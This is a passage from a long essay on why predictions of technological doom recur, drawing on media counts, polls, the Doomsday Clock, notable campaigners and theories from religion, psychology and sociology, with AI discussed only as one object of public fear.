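Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, describe a campaign that ran into this limit. In 2000 the American environmentalist Larry Bohlen suspected that StarLink, a genetically modified maize that regulators had approved only for animal feed, was getting into human food. He sent taco shells to a laboratory, which found StarLink in them, and he took the result to a Washington Post reporter. Kraft recalled its shells four days after the story appeared, other companies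 recalled millions of boxes, and StarLink's developer lost an estimated $100 million. Press coverage of plant biotechnology reached a record but was still modest compared with coverage of other science and food stories, and polls found little effect on public concern. This was partly because the story broke during a very close presidential race and then competed with the disputed vote count in Florida.

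StarLink lost public attention to an election, and in the 1960s nuclear disarmament lost many of its activists to the Vietnam War. Neither the election nor the war was a prophecy of technological doom, so Hilgartner and Bosk's model gives no particular reason to expect one such prophecy to displace another. That would require something like a place in public attention reserved for predictions of doom. Landau-Taylor implies that such a place exists when he suggests in Palladium that a new theory of nuclear doom may arise "to fill this niche".

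The dates don't fit the idea of a reserved place very well. Attention to nuclear war collapsed in 1963 and 1964, but *The Population Bomb* came out in 1968 and began to sell heavily only in 1969, so the place would have been empty for about five years. Global warming is a less clear case, because it became famous in 1988, just as the Cold War was ending. The sociologist Sheldon Ungar (1992) attributes its rise to that summer's extraordinary heat and drought, which created a scare after scientists' claims had attracted little public attention. Warming later lost some of its fame. A hot summer would probably have made news in any year, though this one may have received more coverage because editors had less nuclear news to print.

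### The finite pool of worry

According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, a psychological version of displacement, people have a limited emotional capacity for worry, so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. The psychologist Elke Weber used it in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. After the 2008 recession, people became more doubtful that climate change was real or serious, which gave the hypothesis some support.

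COVID-19 was a much harder test, because it gave almost everyone a new and urgent worry within a few weeks. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19* (2021), surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, when the country was still under fairly strict lockdown. On three of four measures, people considered climate change as serious as before. On the fourth, which measured how serious they thought it was for "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Slightly more people accepted that climate change was real and that humans were causing it.

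When asked which was the bigger threat to Britain's future, 43% of respondents chose COVID-19 and 42% chose climate change. For the world, 33% chose COVID-19 and 55% chose climate change.

Meanwhile, people talked about the climate much less. Evensen and colleagues also collected about 124 million tweets from people in Britain. The share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020.

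Large climate protests took place in Britain between the two surveys, so the surveys could have missed a rise in concern during 2019 that faded by June 2020. Evensen and colleagues consider this possibility but think the pandemic should have affected people far more than protests that very few joined. They suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry since 2008.

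Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found a similar result in the United States, Italy and China in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*. As worry about COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. Worry about the two dangers tended to rise and fall together, and the belief that they were related did not fully explain this. An early version of the work, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), found that attention to terrorism, which few people would connect with a virus, had also fallen while worry about it had not. Attention, rather than worry, therefore seems to be finite. Weber, who had done much to develop the idea of a finite pool of worry, was one of the researchers.

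One later study, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), contradicts this. It used word lists to measure the emotions in nearly 24 million Twitter posts about climate change from 2018 to 2022. Posts expressed less fear and anxiety when COVID-19 surged, even after allowing for news coverage, hurricanes, wildfires and political events. The effect was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years.

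This does not necessarily contradict the surveys. Evensen's panel included people who had stopped writing about the climate, while the Twitter study measured only what people still posted. Frightened people may have been posting about the virus instead, leaving the climate to calmer people or professionals. The surveys are better evidence of what people believed than the posts, which better reflect what people felt like discussing.

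Nobody has run a comparable test over the decades that separate one technological fear from the next. A pandemic lasting two or three years is too short to show whether one fear slowly replaces another as children grow up hearing about a different danger from the one their parents feared.

### Four kinds of apocalypse in three newspapers

The best long record of changing attention is a count of 9,380 "apocalypse" articles published from 1980 to 2023 in the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post, which Erik Bleich and Christopher Star of Middlebury College described in The Conversation. Each article mentioned nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI.

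The papers linked nuclear war to the apocalypse more often than any other threat until the end of the Cold War. In the 1990s climate and disease both overtook it, at roughly equal levels, and by the 2010s the environment was well ahead. After COVID-19 arrived, the papers published almost three times as many articles linking disease to the apocalypse in the first four years of the 2020s as in the whole of the 2010s, or about seven times as many a year. AI hardly appeared before 2016, but in 2023 it overtook nuclear war for the first time.

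The count measures which subject was mentioned most, so it doesn't show whether one fear replaced another, even though it looks that way. The number of articles about disease could have nearly tripled while the number about the climate stayed the same. An article that mentioned two dangers could also count towards both.

Counting a word can also include reporters who call the orange sky above a wildfire apocalyptic without expecting civilisation to end, and miss scientists who discuss human extinction without using the word. The count begins twelve years after Ehrlich's book and has no category for overpopulation or the exhaustion of resources, so it cannot show what happened to those fears. It also covers only three national newspapers with well-educated readers, a narrow sample of what Americans read.

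Bleich and Star treat their count as a measure of public concern, because other researchers have found that the media reflect public opinion more than they direct it. A 2023 poll gives a reason to doubt that measure. That year, as AI was overtaking nuclear war in these newspapers, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about nine possible causes of human extinction. About two-thirds were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons, more than were concerned about AI, which came fifth.

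### Adding fears without dropping them

Polls that cover several dangers at once can directly test whether new fears add to old ones or replace them. The table gives the share of people who chose or named each danger as a likely cause of human extinction.

| Poll | Nuclear war | Climate change | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2016, from a list | 38% | 31% | 27% |
| Britain, January 2022, from a list | 43% | 42% | 30% |
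| Britain, after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, from a list | 61% | 41% | About 30% |
| Britain, 2024, in people's own words | 42% | 58% | 37% |
| United States, 2025, from a list | 51% | 35% | 26% |

The two British polls of 2022 come closest to an experiment. YouGov asked the same question a month before Russia invaded Ukraine and again soon afterwards. The share choosing nuclear war rose by 18 points, while the share choosing climate change fell by only one. All three shares had also risen between YouGov's *Nearly four in ten people* (2016) and January 2022, which again suggests that people are reluctant to drop a fear.

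The format of such polls should, if anything, exaggerate how much one fear displaces another. In the American poll, YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025), people could choose up to three causes, so anyone who had chosen three had to drop one to add another. But those who chose any picked about 2.4 on average, so many could have added another without dropping one.

A list can also suggest answers that people would not have thought of themselves. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) avoided this by asking people to write down, unprompted, the three things most likely to cause human extinction within a hundred years. Climate change came first, but 42% named nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, decades after the last great wave of nuclear protest. Only 9% named AI. People can name a likely cause of extinction without expecting extinction to happen,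 so none of these figures measures belief in a doom prophecy.

Chapman University's *Chapman Survey of American Fears* (2025) helps test whether fears add up or replace one another, because it reports separately how many people are afraid or very afraid of each item. Rankings are poorly suited to this because only one fear can hold each place. Between 2024 and 2025, fear of unemployment rose from 30.1% to 44.6%. If people could only worry so much in total, some other fears should have fallen. Fear of biological warfare barely changed, and fears of air pollution and of climate change in people's own area rose slightly.

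In 2026 harms from AI entered the survey's top ten for the first time. According to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), the fear that AI would harm the political process came third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and the fear that it would hurt the economy came seventh. Both ranked above climate change, but the ranking does not show that fewer people feared climate change than before. The survey also listed at least five harms from AI, which gave AI several chances to reach the top ten, and none of the five was extinction.

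Some people seem inclined to fear many dangers at once. *End of world beliefs are common, diverse* (2026), by the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues, reports that nearly a third of 1,409 Americans believed the world would end in their lifetime. The researchers then asked about economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological risks. People who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it saw greater risk and supported more extreme action, according to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*. Those who thought divine forces would decide the matter were less willing to support prevention. The link could run in either direction, since someone who reads widely about pandemics, war and AI may conclude that the end is near.

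Fears accumulate, but some also fade. Few people now expect poison gas to destroy civilisation, and grey goo has nearly vanished from public discussion. Polls can show that a fear persists only if pollsters ask about it. YouGov's American list included a zombie apocalypse and the death of the bees but not overpopulation.

People can also come to believe in a new danger, in addition to older ones, without paying much less attention to anything else. In a June 2026 poll of 3,008 American voters, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Similarly, many people had long called nuclear war likely, but few mentioned it unprompted.

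### Careers that spanned several fears

In 1932 Leo Szilard, who later warned of the cobalt bomb, read H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free*, a novel about atomic war written before the First World War. The following year he worked out how a nuclear chain reaction might release the energy of the atom. He later said that Wells had made him understand what this would mean, and he assigned his patent to the British navy to keep it secret. In 1939 he drafted the letter, signed by Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt about a German atomic bomb. In 1945 he petitioned against using the American bomb, and in 1962 he founded an organisation to support politicians who favoured arms control.

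The philosopher Bertrand Russell feared first the bomber and later the hydrogen bomb. In *Icarus* (1924), a reply to a hopeful essay by J. B. S. Haldane, he warned that science would mainly increase the power of rulers and might destroy civilisation. In 1936 he argued that air war would be so terrible that Britain should give up armed defence. In 1955 he and Einstein issued a manifesto warning that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and in 1958 he became the first president of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament.

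Paul Ehrlich moved from warning about famine to warning about nuclear winter. Landau-Taylor calls him one of the chief organisers of the nuclear winter campaign, and an article on the biological effects of nuclear war, with Ehrlich as lead author, appeared in *Science* alongside the TTAPS paper. John Holdren, who had joined Ehrlich's bet on metals, later led an international group of scientists working for disarmament, and then advised President Obama on science, including climate change. Carl Sagan publicised nuclear winter in 1983 and warned a Senate hearing about global warming in 1985.

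Sagan's research can explain why he warned of both global warming and nuclear winter. He had studied how carbon dioxide heats Venus and how dust cools the surface of Mars, and both warming and nuclear winter depend on how the air affects sunlight and heat. This is a simpler explanation than the one a sceptic may suspect, that people who warned of several catastrophes were attached to catastrophe itself and changed only its cause. Ehrlich, a biologist, also had relevant expertise on what cold and darkness would do to plants. But he had already been badly wrong about famine, and expertise would not have corrected a habit of overconfidence.

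Four or five famous people are also weak evidence about campaigners in general. People remember Russell and Ehrlich partly because they kept returning to the news, and no one has counted the activists who worked on one danger and then stopped campaigning.

The best-known warnings have often come from people who worked on the technology and wanted it to succeed. Szilard helped start the bomb project, Paul Berg was splicing DNA when he called for a moratorium, and Eric Drexler was promoting nanotechnology when he described grey goo. Eliezer Yudkowsky began by trying to build a superintelligent machine. None of the four needed an earlier campaign to alarm them.

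### The Doomsday Clock

Organisations are easier to trace than individuals because they keep the same name when their work changes. Greenpeace began in 1971 with a voyage to stop an American nuclear test in Alaska, then campaigned to protect whales, and now works largely on climate change. The most striking example is the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded in Chicago in 1945 by scientists from the atomic bomb project.

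In 1947 the Bulletin put a clock on its cover with the hands at seven minutes to midnight, with midnight standing for catastrophe. The artist, Martyl Langsdorf, chose seven minutes because it looked right on the page. The editor began moving the hands in 1949, after the first Soviet nuclear test, and a board of experts now sets them each year.

| Year | Time to midnight | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
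| 1947 | 7 minutes | The designer's choice |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | Hydrogen bomb tests |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | Partial Test Ban Treaty |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War and a treaty to cut arsenals |
| 2007 | 5 minutes | Nuclear weapons and, for the first time, climate change |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and AI |

Landau-Taylor dates the Clock's first mention of AI destroying humanity to 2024, though earlier statements had discussed AI in weapons and military command. The Conversation notes that nuclear war is still the Bulletin's main concern, followed by climate, biology and AI. The Bulletin has therefore added new fears to its original one instead of replacing it.

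The Clock's settings are hard to compare across time because the Bulletin has added dangers to it. In 2026 the hands stood closer to midnight than in 1953, when both superpowers were first testing hydrogen bombs, but they now represent more than nuclear war. Even if none of the dangers had grown since 1953, the combined danger would be larger with four on the list than with one. The Bulletin does not publish a probability for each danger, so readers cannot tell how much of the movement comes from the longer list.

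Landau-Taylor accuses the Bulletin of turning its scientists' subjective feeling of doom into an annual media spectacle. He is right that the Doomsday Clock measures nothing, but the Bulletin calls it a metaphor and publishes a statement of its reasons each year. A reader who remembers only the number of seconds will probably mistake an expert opinion for a measurement.

### Borrowed images and remedies

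The phrase "population bomb" was powerful because it recalled Hiroshima. It suggests a disaster that will happen in an instant, after a countdown, but that someone might still prevent. Populations change much more slowly. Even a famine takes months, and births respond to policy over decades. The phrase made a slow process sound urgent, and it may have made predicting a single date for disaster seem more reasonable than the evidence justified.

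In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Washington research institute CSIS, James Lewis argues that nuclear war was the only technological danger that ever threatened humanity's existence, and that people modeled imaginary dangers on it. Audiences learned from films such as *On the Beach*, *Dr. Strangelove* and *Godzilla* that uncontrolled science puts humanity at risk, and he thinks people now apply that story to AI.

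The history of these images only partly supports him. In *The Terminator* (1984), a computer network starts a nuclear war to destroy its makers, so the two fears did mix in popular culture. But robots exterminate humanity in the 1920 play *R.U.R.*, and Churchill was writing about mankind's self-destruction in 1924. The idea predates nuclear weapons, which gave it a real example and much larger audiences. The origin of these images is also not evidence about whether AI is dangerous, even if they all came from old films.

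Landau-Taylor observes that people have also called for the same remedy, world government or something like it, in response to every feared technology since the bomber. Clement Attlee, the clearest link, wanted international control of civil aviation in 1932. In November 1945, as prime minister, he joined the American and Canadian leaders in proposing a United Nations commission to control atomic energy. The United States then proposed an international authority that would own or manage the dangerous parts of the atomic industry, and the Soviet Union rejected it. In January 1947 Attlee's government secretly decided to build a British bomb.

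Ehrlich and Holdren suggested a "Planetary Regime" for population, resources and the environment in a 1977 textbook. But people can arrive at similar remedies independently. Aircraft, radiation and carbon dioxide all cross borders, and a country that gives up a useful technology alone may fall behind its rivals. Anyone who considers these problems is likely to propose some form of international control, even without knowing what Attlee said. The ozone treaty also showed that countries can restrict a dangerous product together while keeping their own governments.

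Calls for a pause have a similar history. The Bishop of Ripon proposed closing laboratories for ten years in 1927, the nuclear powers halted their tests from 1958 to 1961, and biologists postponed some DNA experiments in 1974. In one case the borrowing is certain, because AI researchers who met in 2017 to agree on principles for their field chose Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. In 2023 many people signed an open letter asking for a pause in training the largest AI systems. The biologists' example is encouraging but unusual, since few laboratories could do the experiments and most of the researchers knew one another.

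### Fears that stayed marginal

In Hilgartner and Bosk's account, most problems stay obscure, so the famous fears need more explaining than the forgotten ones. Still, some lesser-known fears seem to have had everything they needed to become famous. An engineered pandemic could in principle kill more people than a nuclear war. A nuclear weapon exploded high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy that can damage electrical equipment across a very wide area. In 1962 an American test over the Pacific put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away.

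Landau-Taylor says these fears stayed small because they fit less neatly into the story of industrial civilisation destroying itself through pride, and because the most competent activists chose other causes. The first reason is weak for pandemics, since the scientist who creates a plague in a laboratory is an old figure in stories about scientific pride. It works somewhat better for EMP, which would usually be the act of a foreign enemy.

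People say they fear these things when asked. Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 11 High to Low* (2025) found that 52.3% of Americans were afraid or very afraid of biological warfare, 48.8% of climate change and 47.1% of a collapse of the electrical grid. The survey covered 1,015 adults and has a margin of error of 3.6 points, so the three are nearly level. But engineered pandemics and EMP lack a large movement and constant attention. Many respondents may also have been thinking of a grid failure caused by a storm rather than by an EMP.

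Part of the explanation may be who handles the problem. Nisbet and Huge distinguish technical agencies, where a few officials, scientists and companies settle matters quietly, from political bodies such as Congress, where more people take part and journalists pay more attention. American plant biotechnology stayed mostly with the agencies. The main remedies for EMP have too, and they include protecting transformers and storing spare parts, which engineers and electricity companies can do without a mass movement. The supporters of these measures who did seek publicity were often conservatives who also wanted missile defence, which probably limited their appeal to people who had marched against nuclear weapons. EMP is also more obviously a threat to a country than to humanity.

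Many specialists in biological security avoid discussing details in public, because a vivid and accurate account of how to make a worse virus might help someone make one. Sagan could describe nuclear winter in a Sunday supplement without helping anyone build a bomb. The specialists' caution makes it harder to produce anything like *The Population Bomb*.

No large movement to restrict dangerous virus research followed COVID-19, though the pandemic should have removed many of the obstacles to a mass fear of engineered pandemics. It killed millions of people and dominated the news for two years, and in several American polls since 2021 most respondents have said that the virus probably came from a laboratory. Much of the public argument was about whom to blame for that pandemic, and no campaigner with an audience like Ehrlich's or Sagan's turned the argument to the next one.

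## Explanations of why the expectation keeps returning

Scholars have traced the recurring expectation of technological doom to religion, war, class interest, the psychology of risk and the growing power of technology itself. Nearly all of these explanations fit the years after 1918, because scholars developed them with those years or later ones in mind. They fit the first industrial revolution less easily. It began around 1770 and brought steam engines, factories and crowded towns to Britain without mass fear that machines would end civilisation. A good explanation should account for both the dread after 1918 and its absence a century earlier.

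People in the earlier period were capable of panic. Parisians expected a comet to destroy the world in 1773. English workers known as Luddites smashed textile machines from 1811 to 1816, but they feared for their wages. According to Landau-Taylor in Palladium, Benjamin Franklin realised when he saw early balloons that air power would transform war, and he hoped it would convince rulers that wars were foolish.

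So much changed between 1800 and 1918 that several explanations may pass this test, and passing it proves little. Failing it is more informative.

### Growing destructive power

The simplest explanation is that technology became more destructive and people noticed. A bursting boiler could kill everyone near it, but no number of steam engines threatened a whole country. By 1918 aeroplanes had killed people in London, far from any battlefield, and chemists were still inventing new gases. Boyer (1998) notes in *Fallout* that by the mid-1950s there were hydrogen bombs a thousand times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. If this explanation is right, dread should begin once a technology can plausibly destroy cities, and focus on the most destructive technologies.

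*A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) quotes the astronomer Martin Rees's observation that nature caused the worst disasters for most of history, while people directly caused the greatest catastrophes of the twentieth century. Environmental fears followed a similar course. In 1821, during the first industrial revolution, the French utopian Charles Fourier wrote that cutting down forests was ruining the climate. Such worries stayed marginal until after 1945, when population, industry and environmental damage all grew much faster.

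Landau-Taylor's figures on war deaths seem to contradict this explanation. He writes that the First World War killed about as large a share of the population as the Seven Years' War or the Napoleonic Wars. The Second World War killed around 7% of Europeans, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648, when armies fought with pikes and muskets. He thinks tanks, aircraft and other new weapons probably caused less than a tenth of the deaths in the Second World War.

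These figures measure how many people armies killed, not how many they could have killed or how quickly. The Second World War killed the same share of Europeans in six years that the Thirty Years' War killed in thirty, so the annual rate was about five times as high. Landau-Taylor also points out that the Mongols killed more people in Baghdad by hand than the Americans killed with atomic bombs. But the Mongols needed an army inside the city, whereas one aircraft could drop each bomb. The interwar prophets worried about where this trend would lead. Landau-Taylor agrees that the trend is real and thinks we are surely closer to a technological catastrophe today than in 1918.

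Growing destructive power explains why the dread began when it did, but not as much of what followed. American alarm about nuclear weapons collapsed after 1963 while the arsenals kept growing, and engineered pandemics have never inspired a mass movement. Ignorance explains some of this. During the Cuban missile crisis, an officer on a Soviet submarine overruled a commander who wanted to use nuclear weapons, but few people knew of this until 2002. However, ignorance doesn't explain why Americans lost interest in weapons they knew existed. The other explanations are most useful if they can show why alarm falls while a danger remains, or why people fear one technology more than another.

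### Lost faith in progress

Landau-Taylor argues that the First World War destroyed many Europeans' view of the world, because they had believed humanity was leaving such wars behind. Since then, he says, most people in the West have assumed that it is human nature to destroy ourselves with technology. This would explain why dread began abruptly after 1918 and why almost any later invention could provoke it, since every invention is a product of the progress that people had stopped trusting.

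Fiction of the period supports his timing. SF Encyclopedia's *End of the World* describes a "dramatic upwelling" of apocalyptic stories after the First World War. Many were bitter parables in which people deserve to lose civilisation because they cannot stop fighting. Religious writers noticed the same change of mood. In 1948 the American Bible scholar Wilbur Smith recalled that in his youth people had generally felt they were on the verge of a golden age. Boyer reports that Smith gleefully quoted theologians who, before 1914, had expected human effort to bring about the Kingdom of God.

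The Napoleonic Wars are a good test of this explanation. By Landau-Taylor's own estimate, they were about as deadly per head as the First World War, and they followed the collapse of the French Revolution's great hopes for human improvement. Some gloomy books appeared, including Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville's *The Last Man* (1805) and Mary Shelley's novel of the same name (1826). But Shelley's humans die of a plague, and neither book started a mass fear of machines. The soldiers of 1815 fought with muskets and cannon much like their grandfathers'. Disappointment with progress seems to turn into fear of technology only when there is a frightening new technology.

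Landau-Taylor could reasonably reply that ordinary people in 1815 had little faith in technological progress to lose, because machines did not transform daily life in the cities until the 1860s. But people did not lose faith in progress once and for all in 1914. *The Care of Our Hybrid Selves* dates the turn from optimism to pessimism among philosophers of technology to the mid-twentieth century, after the atomic bomb and the first signs of an environmental crisis. Many Americans in the 1960s also had great hopes for civilian nuclear power, though they had recently been terrified of nuclear weapons.

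### Elites in times of change

Harper suggests that "extinction panics" are partly elite panics, which prominent people create and spread when social change threatens their privileges. Besides Churchill and Haldane, his examples from the 1920s include the philosopher F. C. S. Schiller, a supporter of eugenics, who wrote in 1924 that "our best prophets are growing very anxious about our future". Another is the detective novelist R. Austin Freeman, who argued in 1921 that dependence on machines was degrading humanity and might destroy it.

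The first industrial revolution is a serious problem for this explanation. Between 1789 and 1848 revolutionaries overthrew several European kings and executed one of them, so the upper classes had far more reason to fear for their position than Churchill did in 1924. They feared mobs and republicans but did not predict that steam engines would end civilisation. Harper mentions a burst of talk about extinction in early nineteenth-century England, but he attributes it to new theories about fossils and geology.

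Harper's explanation is also hard to test, because almost anyone with a national audience belongs to some kind of elite, so any famous prophecy will look like an elite panic. The thousands who marched against nuclear tests in 1960 can hardly all have been defending their privileges, and Harper accepts that the Cold War fears were grounded in real threats. His account is better at explaining why so many prophets describe people as naturally violent and selfish, since those who fear losing power often think badly of everyone else.

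### Religion in a secular form

In *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957), the historian Norman Cohn studied medieval movements that expected the world to be transformed suddenly and completely. He found that they often attracted uprooted poor people in fast-growing districts where traditional ties had weakened, such as the cloth towns of Flanders. He saw similar hopes in Nazism and communism. Other writers have extended this idea to technological doom, arguing that many people stopped believing in God but kept the story of a sinful world approaching its judgement.

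If Cohn was right about who joins such movements, the first industrial revolution should have produced many of them, and it did. Joanna Southcott, a former servant from Devon, had many thousands of followers when she died in 1814. In America, the followers of the preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. But both groups expected God, rather than machines, to end the present world. Predictions of doom may have become technological only once enough people had stopped believing in a God who would do this. That would explain why machines inspired no such predictions in 1800, but not why the fear of technology appeared so suddenly after 1918, since religious belief declined slowly and unevenly.

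Boyer's *When Time Shall Be No More* (1992, partly reprinted in his *Fallout*) shows that interpreters of biblical prophecy worked new technology into their predictions instead of abandoning them. Before 1945 they usually expected the world to end through earthquakes, comets, volcanoes or a direct act of God. Within months of Hiroshima, many had decided that a biblical passage about the elements melting "with fervent heat" described an atomic explosion. The evangelist Hal Lindsey's *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970) interpreted biblical prophecies as descriptions of nuclear war. It was the decade's best-selling nonfiction book, during years when most Americans had stopped paying attention to nuclear weapons.

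Boyer concludes that the rise and fall of nuclear fear apparently did not affect the prophecy writers. Their belief rested on a text that stayed the same whether governments signed treaties or tested bombs. Other people's fear of nuclear war fell sharply after the test ban treaty of 1963. If that fear had been a religious conviction in disguise, it should have been as steady as the prophecy writers' belief.

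The usual objection is that secular doom lacks redemption. Beard and Bronson point out that religious accounts of the end always let humanity continue on Earth, in an afterlife or through a cycle of rebirth. Weeks after Hiroshima, the radio preacher Donald Barnhouse assured fellow believers that if atomic bombs fell, "we shall be in heaven the next second". In 1950 the historian Perry Miller contrasted the Puritans, who saw profound meaning in the end of the world, with his contemporaries, who feared it would have none.

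This difference affected what people did. Atomic scientists described the horrors of nuclear war to win support for international control of the bomb, while Smith described them to show that humanity's situation was hopeless. He warned that world government without God's blessing would lead to tyranny under the Antichrist. People who expected rescue from heaven had less reason to support a treaty.

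Some secular stories do include redemption. Watson's *Doomsday--And Beyond* reviews the historian Warren Wagar's study of more than 300 fictional accounts of the end of the world. Wagar concluded that most could be read as signs of a growing belief that a new and perhaps better civilisation would replace the present one. But readers who enjoy a fresh start in fiction may still fear a real war.

Predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) are the closest secular match to religious prophecy, because in some of them the alternative to extinction is utopia. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) compares the two in six stages, from a corrupt world through suffering and rescue to paradise. The stages are so broad that scientists diverting an asteroid would fit several of them. Thelot also thinks the resemblance makes the warnings less relevant to policy, but a flood warning can sound like the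 story of Noah and still be correct.

### Dread, novelty and cascades

In *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described two groups of characteristics that help explain why people fear some technologies much more than others. People dread risks that seem uncontrollable, involuntary, catastrophic and fatal. They also see risks as "unknown" when they are new, invisible, slow to take effect or poorly understood by scientists. In one study, experts and three groups of lay people rated thirty activities and technologies on nine such characteristics. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end on every undesirable characteristic.

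Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, list similar traits that make a risk less acceptable. The table applies some of them to the two periods.

| Trait | Factory machinery, about 1800 | Gas and bombers, 1918 |
|---|---|---|
| New | Yes | Yes |
| Made by people | Yes | Yes |
| Dangerous to children | Yes, especially child workers | Yes |
| Outside the victim's control | Partly | Almost entirely |
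| Able to kill very many people at once | No | Yes |

The clearest difference between the bombers of 1918 and the factory machinery of 1800 is that bombers could kill very many people at once. Both were equally new, so novelty cannot explain the different reactions to them. Slovic's research therefore largely supports the plain explanation that destructive power had grown. It is less good at predicting which technologies people feared later. Coal and oil are familiar and useful, and the warming they cause is gradual, yet millions of young people came to believe that climate change had doomed humanity. Engineered viruses have nearly every trait on Slovic's list but have inspired much less campaigning.

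Familiarity seems to calm smaller fears. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that people are less likely to think a technology corrupts the young if they have personal experience of it. Familiarity does not seem to have calmed fears of doom as much. Most Americans alive in 2025 had grown up with nuclear weapons, but nearly half still expected a nuclear war within ten years.

Psychological traits also cannot explain why millions of people become afraid of the same thing at the same time. Kuran and Sunstein attribute this to an "availability cascade". People often judge how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. After a dramatic event, a few people express alarm. Others who know little about the subject take that alarm as evidence and repeat it, while some doubters agree in public or stay silent because they want approval. Each new statement makes the danger easier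 to recall, which persuades still more people. Activists, companies and officials can start or strengthen a cascade for their own purposes. Kuran and Sunstein stress that cascades sometimes do good by drawing attention to serious problems that people have neglected.

The First World War was a dramatic event, and the League of Nations officials who reprinted Churchill's essay were trying to spread alarm in this way. Cheap newspapers had also made it easier to frighten a whole country than it was in 1800, though the panic over Halley's comet in 1910 shows that they could do so before the war. The war added real examples of machines killing civilians in their homes. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What?*, argues that nations fear different risks partly because different examples come to mind. That may be one reason so much of the interwar evidence comes from Britain, whose capital had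 already been bombed.

The part of the theory about seeking approval fits nuclear war poorly. If many people only pretended to be afraid, they should have expressed more fear in public than to pollsters. The polls suggest the opposite, since many people called nuclear war likely when asked but seldom raised the subject themselves.

### Whom people want to blame

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that people face too many dangers to worry about all of them, so each society picks the ones that help it assign blame. The Lele, a people of central Africa, suffered from many serious diseases, but by Douglas's account they worried mainly about lightning, infertility and bronchitis, which they blamed on particular kinds of wrongdoing. Douglas and Wildavsky thought American environmental groups did something similar. These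 groups were voluntary and egalitarian and had few ways to keep members, and they stayed united by blaming large companies and the government for hidden dangers.

This helps explain why nuclear power and industrial pollution attracted large protest movements, since big organisations were responsible for both. It does much less to explain how technological dread began. Early British socialists and trade unionists had powerful factory owners to blame, but accused them of causing poverty rather than the end of civilisation. After 1918, some of the most famous prophets were conservatives at the centre of power. Baldwin even blamed the young men who would fly the bombers.

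Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, used the cultural approach to criticise Sunstein, who had treated many public fears as irrational and wanted to give more power to experts insulated from politics. They argued that people judge claims about danger partly by whether those claims fit their values, such as their attitudes to authority and equality. If so, a dispute about a technology may also be a dispute about how society should be organised, which experts cannot settle by correcting factual errors. However, politics has not always divided people over technological doom. In the 1980s, ideology made little difference to Americans' beliefs about nuclear war.

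### Research that starts again

Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, explains why worries about children and new media keep returning. The number of radios in the United States grew from 1.5 million in 1923 to 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Researchers later asked almost the same questions about television, video games and social media.

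In Orben's account, parents become alarmed as a new technology spreads. Politicians gain attention by promising to act, but leave scientists to find the answers. The scientists have no shared theory for building on research into earlier technologies, so they begin by asking whether the new one harms all children. They gradually learn that its effects depend on the child and the content, but by then another technology has become popular and the process starts again.

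This cycle explains fear of new media, which is different from fear of technological doom. In the eighteenth century people worried that novels were addictive and encouraged immoral behaviour, but they did not expect machines to end civilisation. This suggests that the two fears have different causes.

Orben's point about wasted research applies only partly to doom prophecies, because knowledge about particular dangers does accumulate. Scientists studying nuclear winter built on earlier work about dust on Mars and have improved their models for forty years. Governments have been much worse at learning from past alarms, for example in the British casualty forecasts of the 1930s and the spending on Y2K. Each generation of officials seems to start almost from nothing in judging how far to trust an alarm.

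### Prophesying in order to be wrong

The German philosopher Günther Anders spent much of his life writing about the atomic bomb. He argued that people could now make things whose effects they could not imagine, so they needed to frighten themselves into understanding what they had made. He accepted that nuclear doom differed from religious prophecy, calling it an apocalypse without a kingdom to follow. He said that people like him predicted the end only in the hope of being wrong. In his version of the story of Noah, nobody listens to the warnings, so Noah puts on mourning clothes and grieves in public for everyone who will die tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to help build the ark, so that the prediction may prove false.

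Hans Jonas, another German-born philosopher, turned a similar idea into a rule in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that when a technology might endanger humanity's existence, people should give more weight to the bad forecast than the good one. He thought it would be very unfair to mock the alarmists if the disaster did not happen, because their warning might have prevented it.

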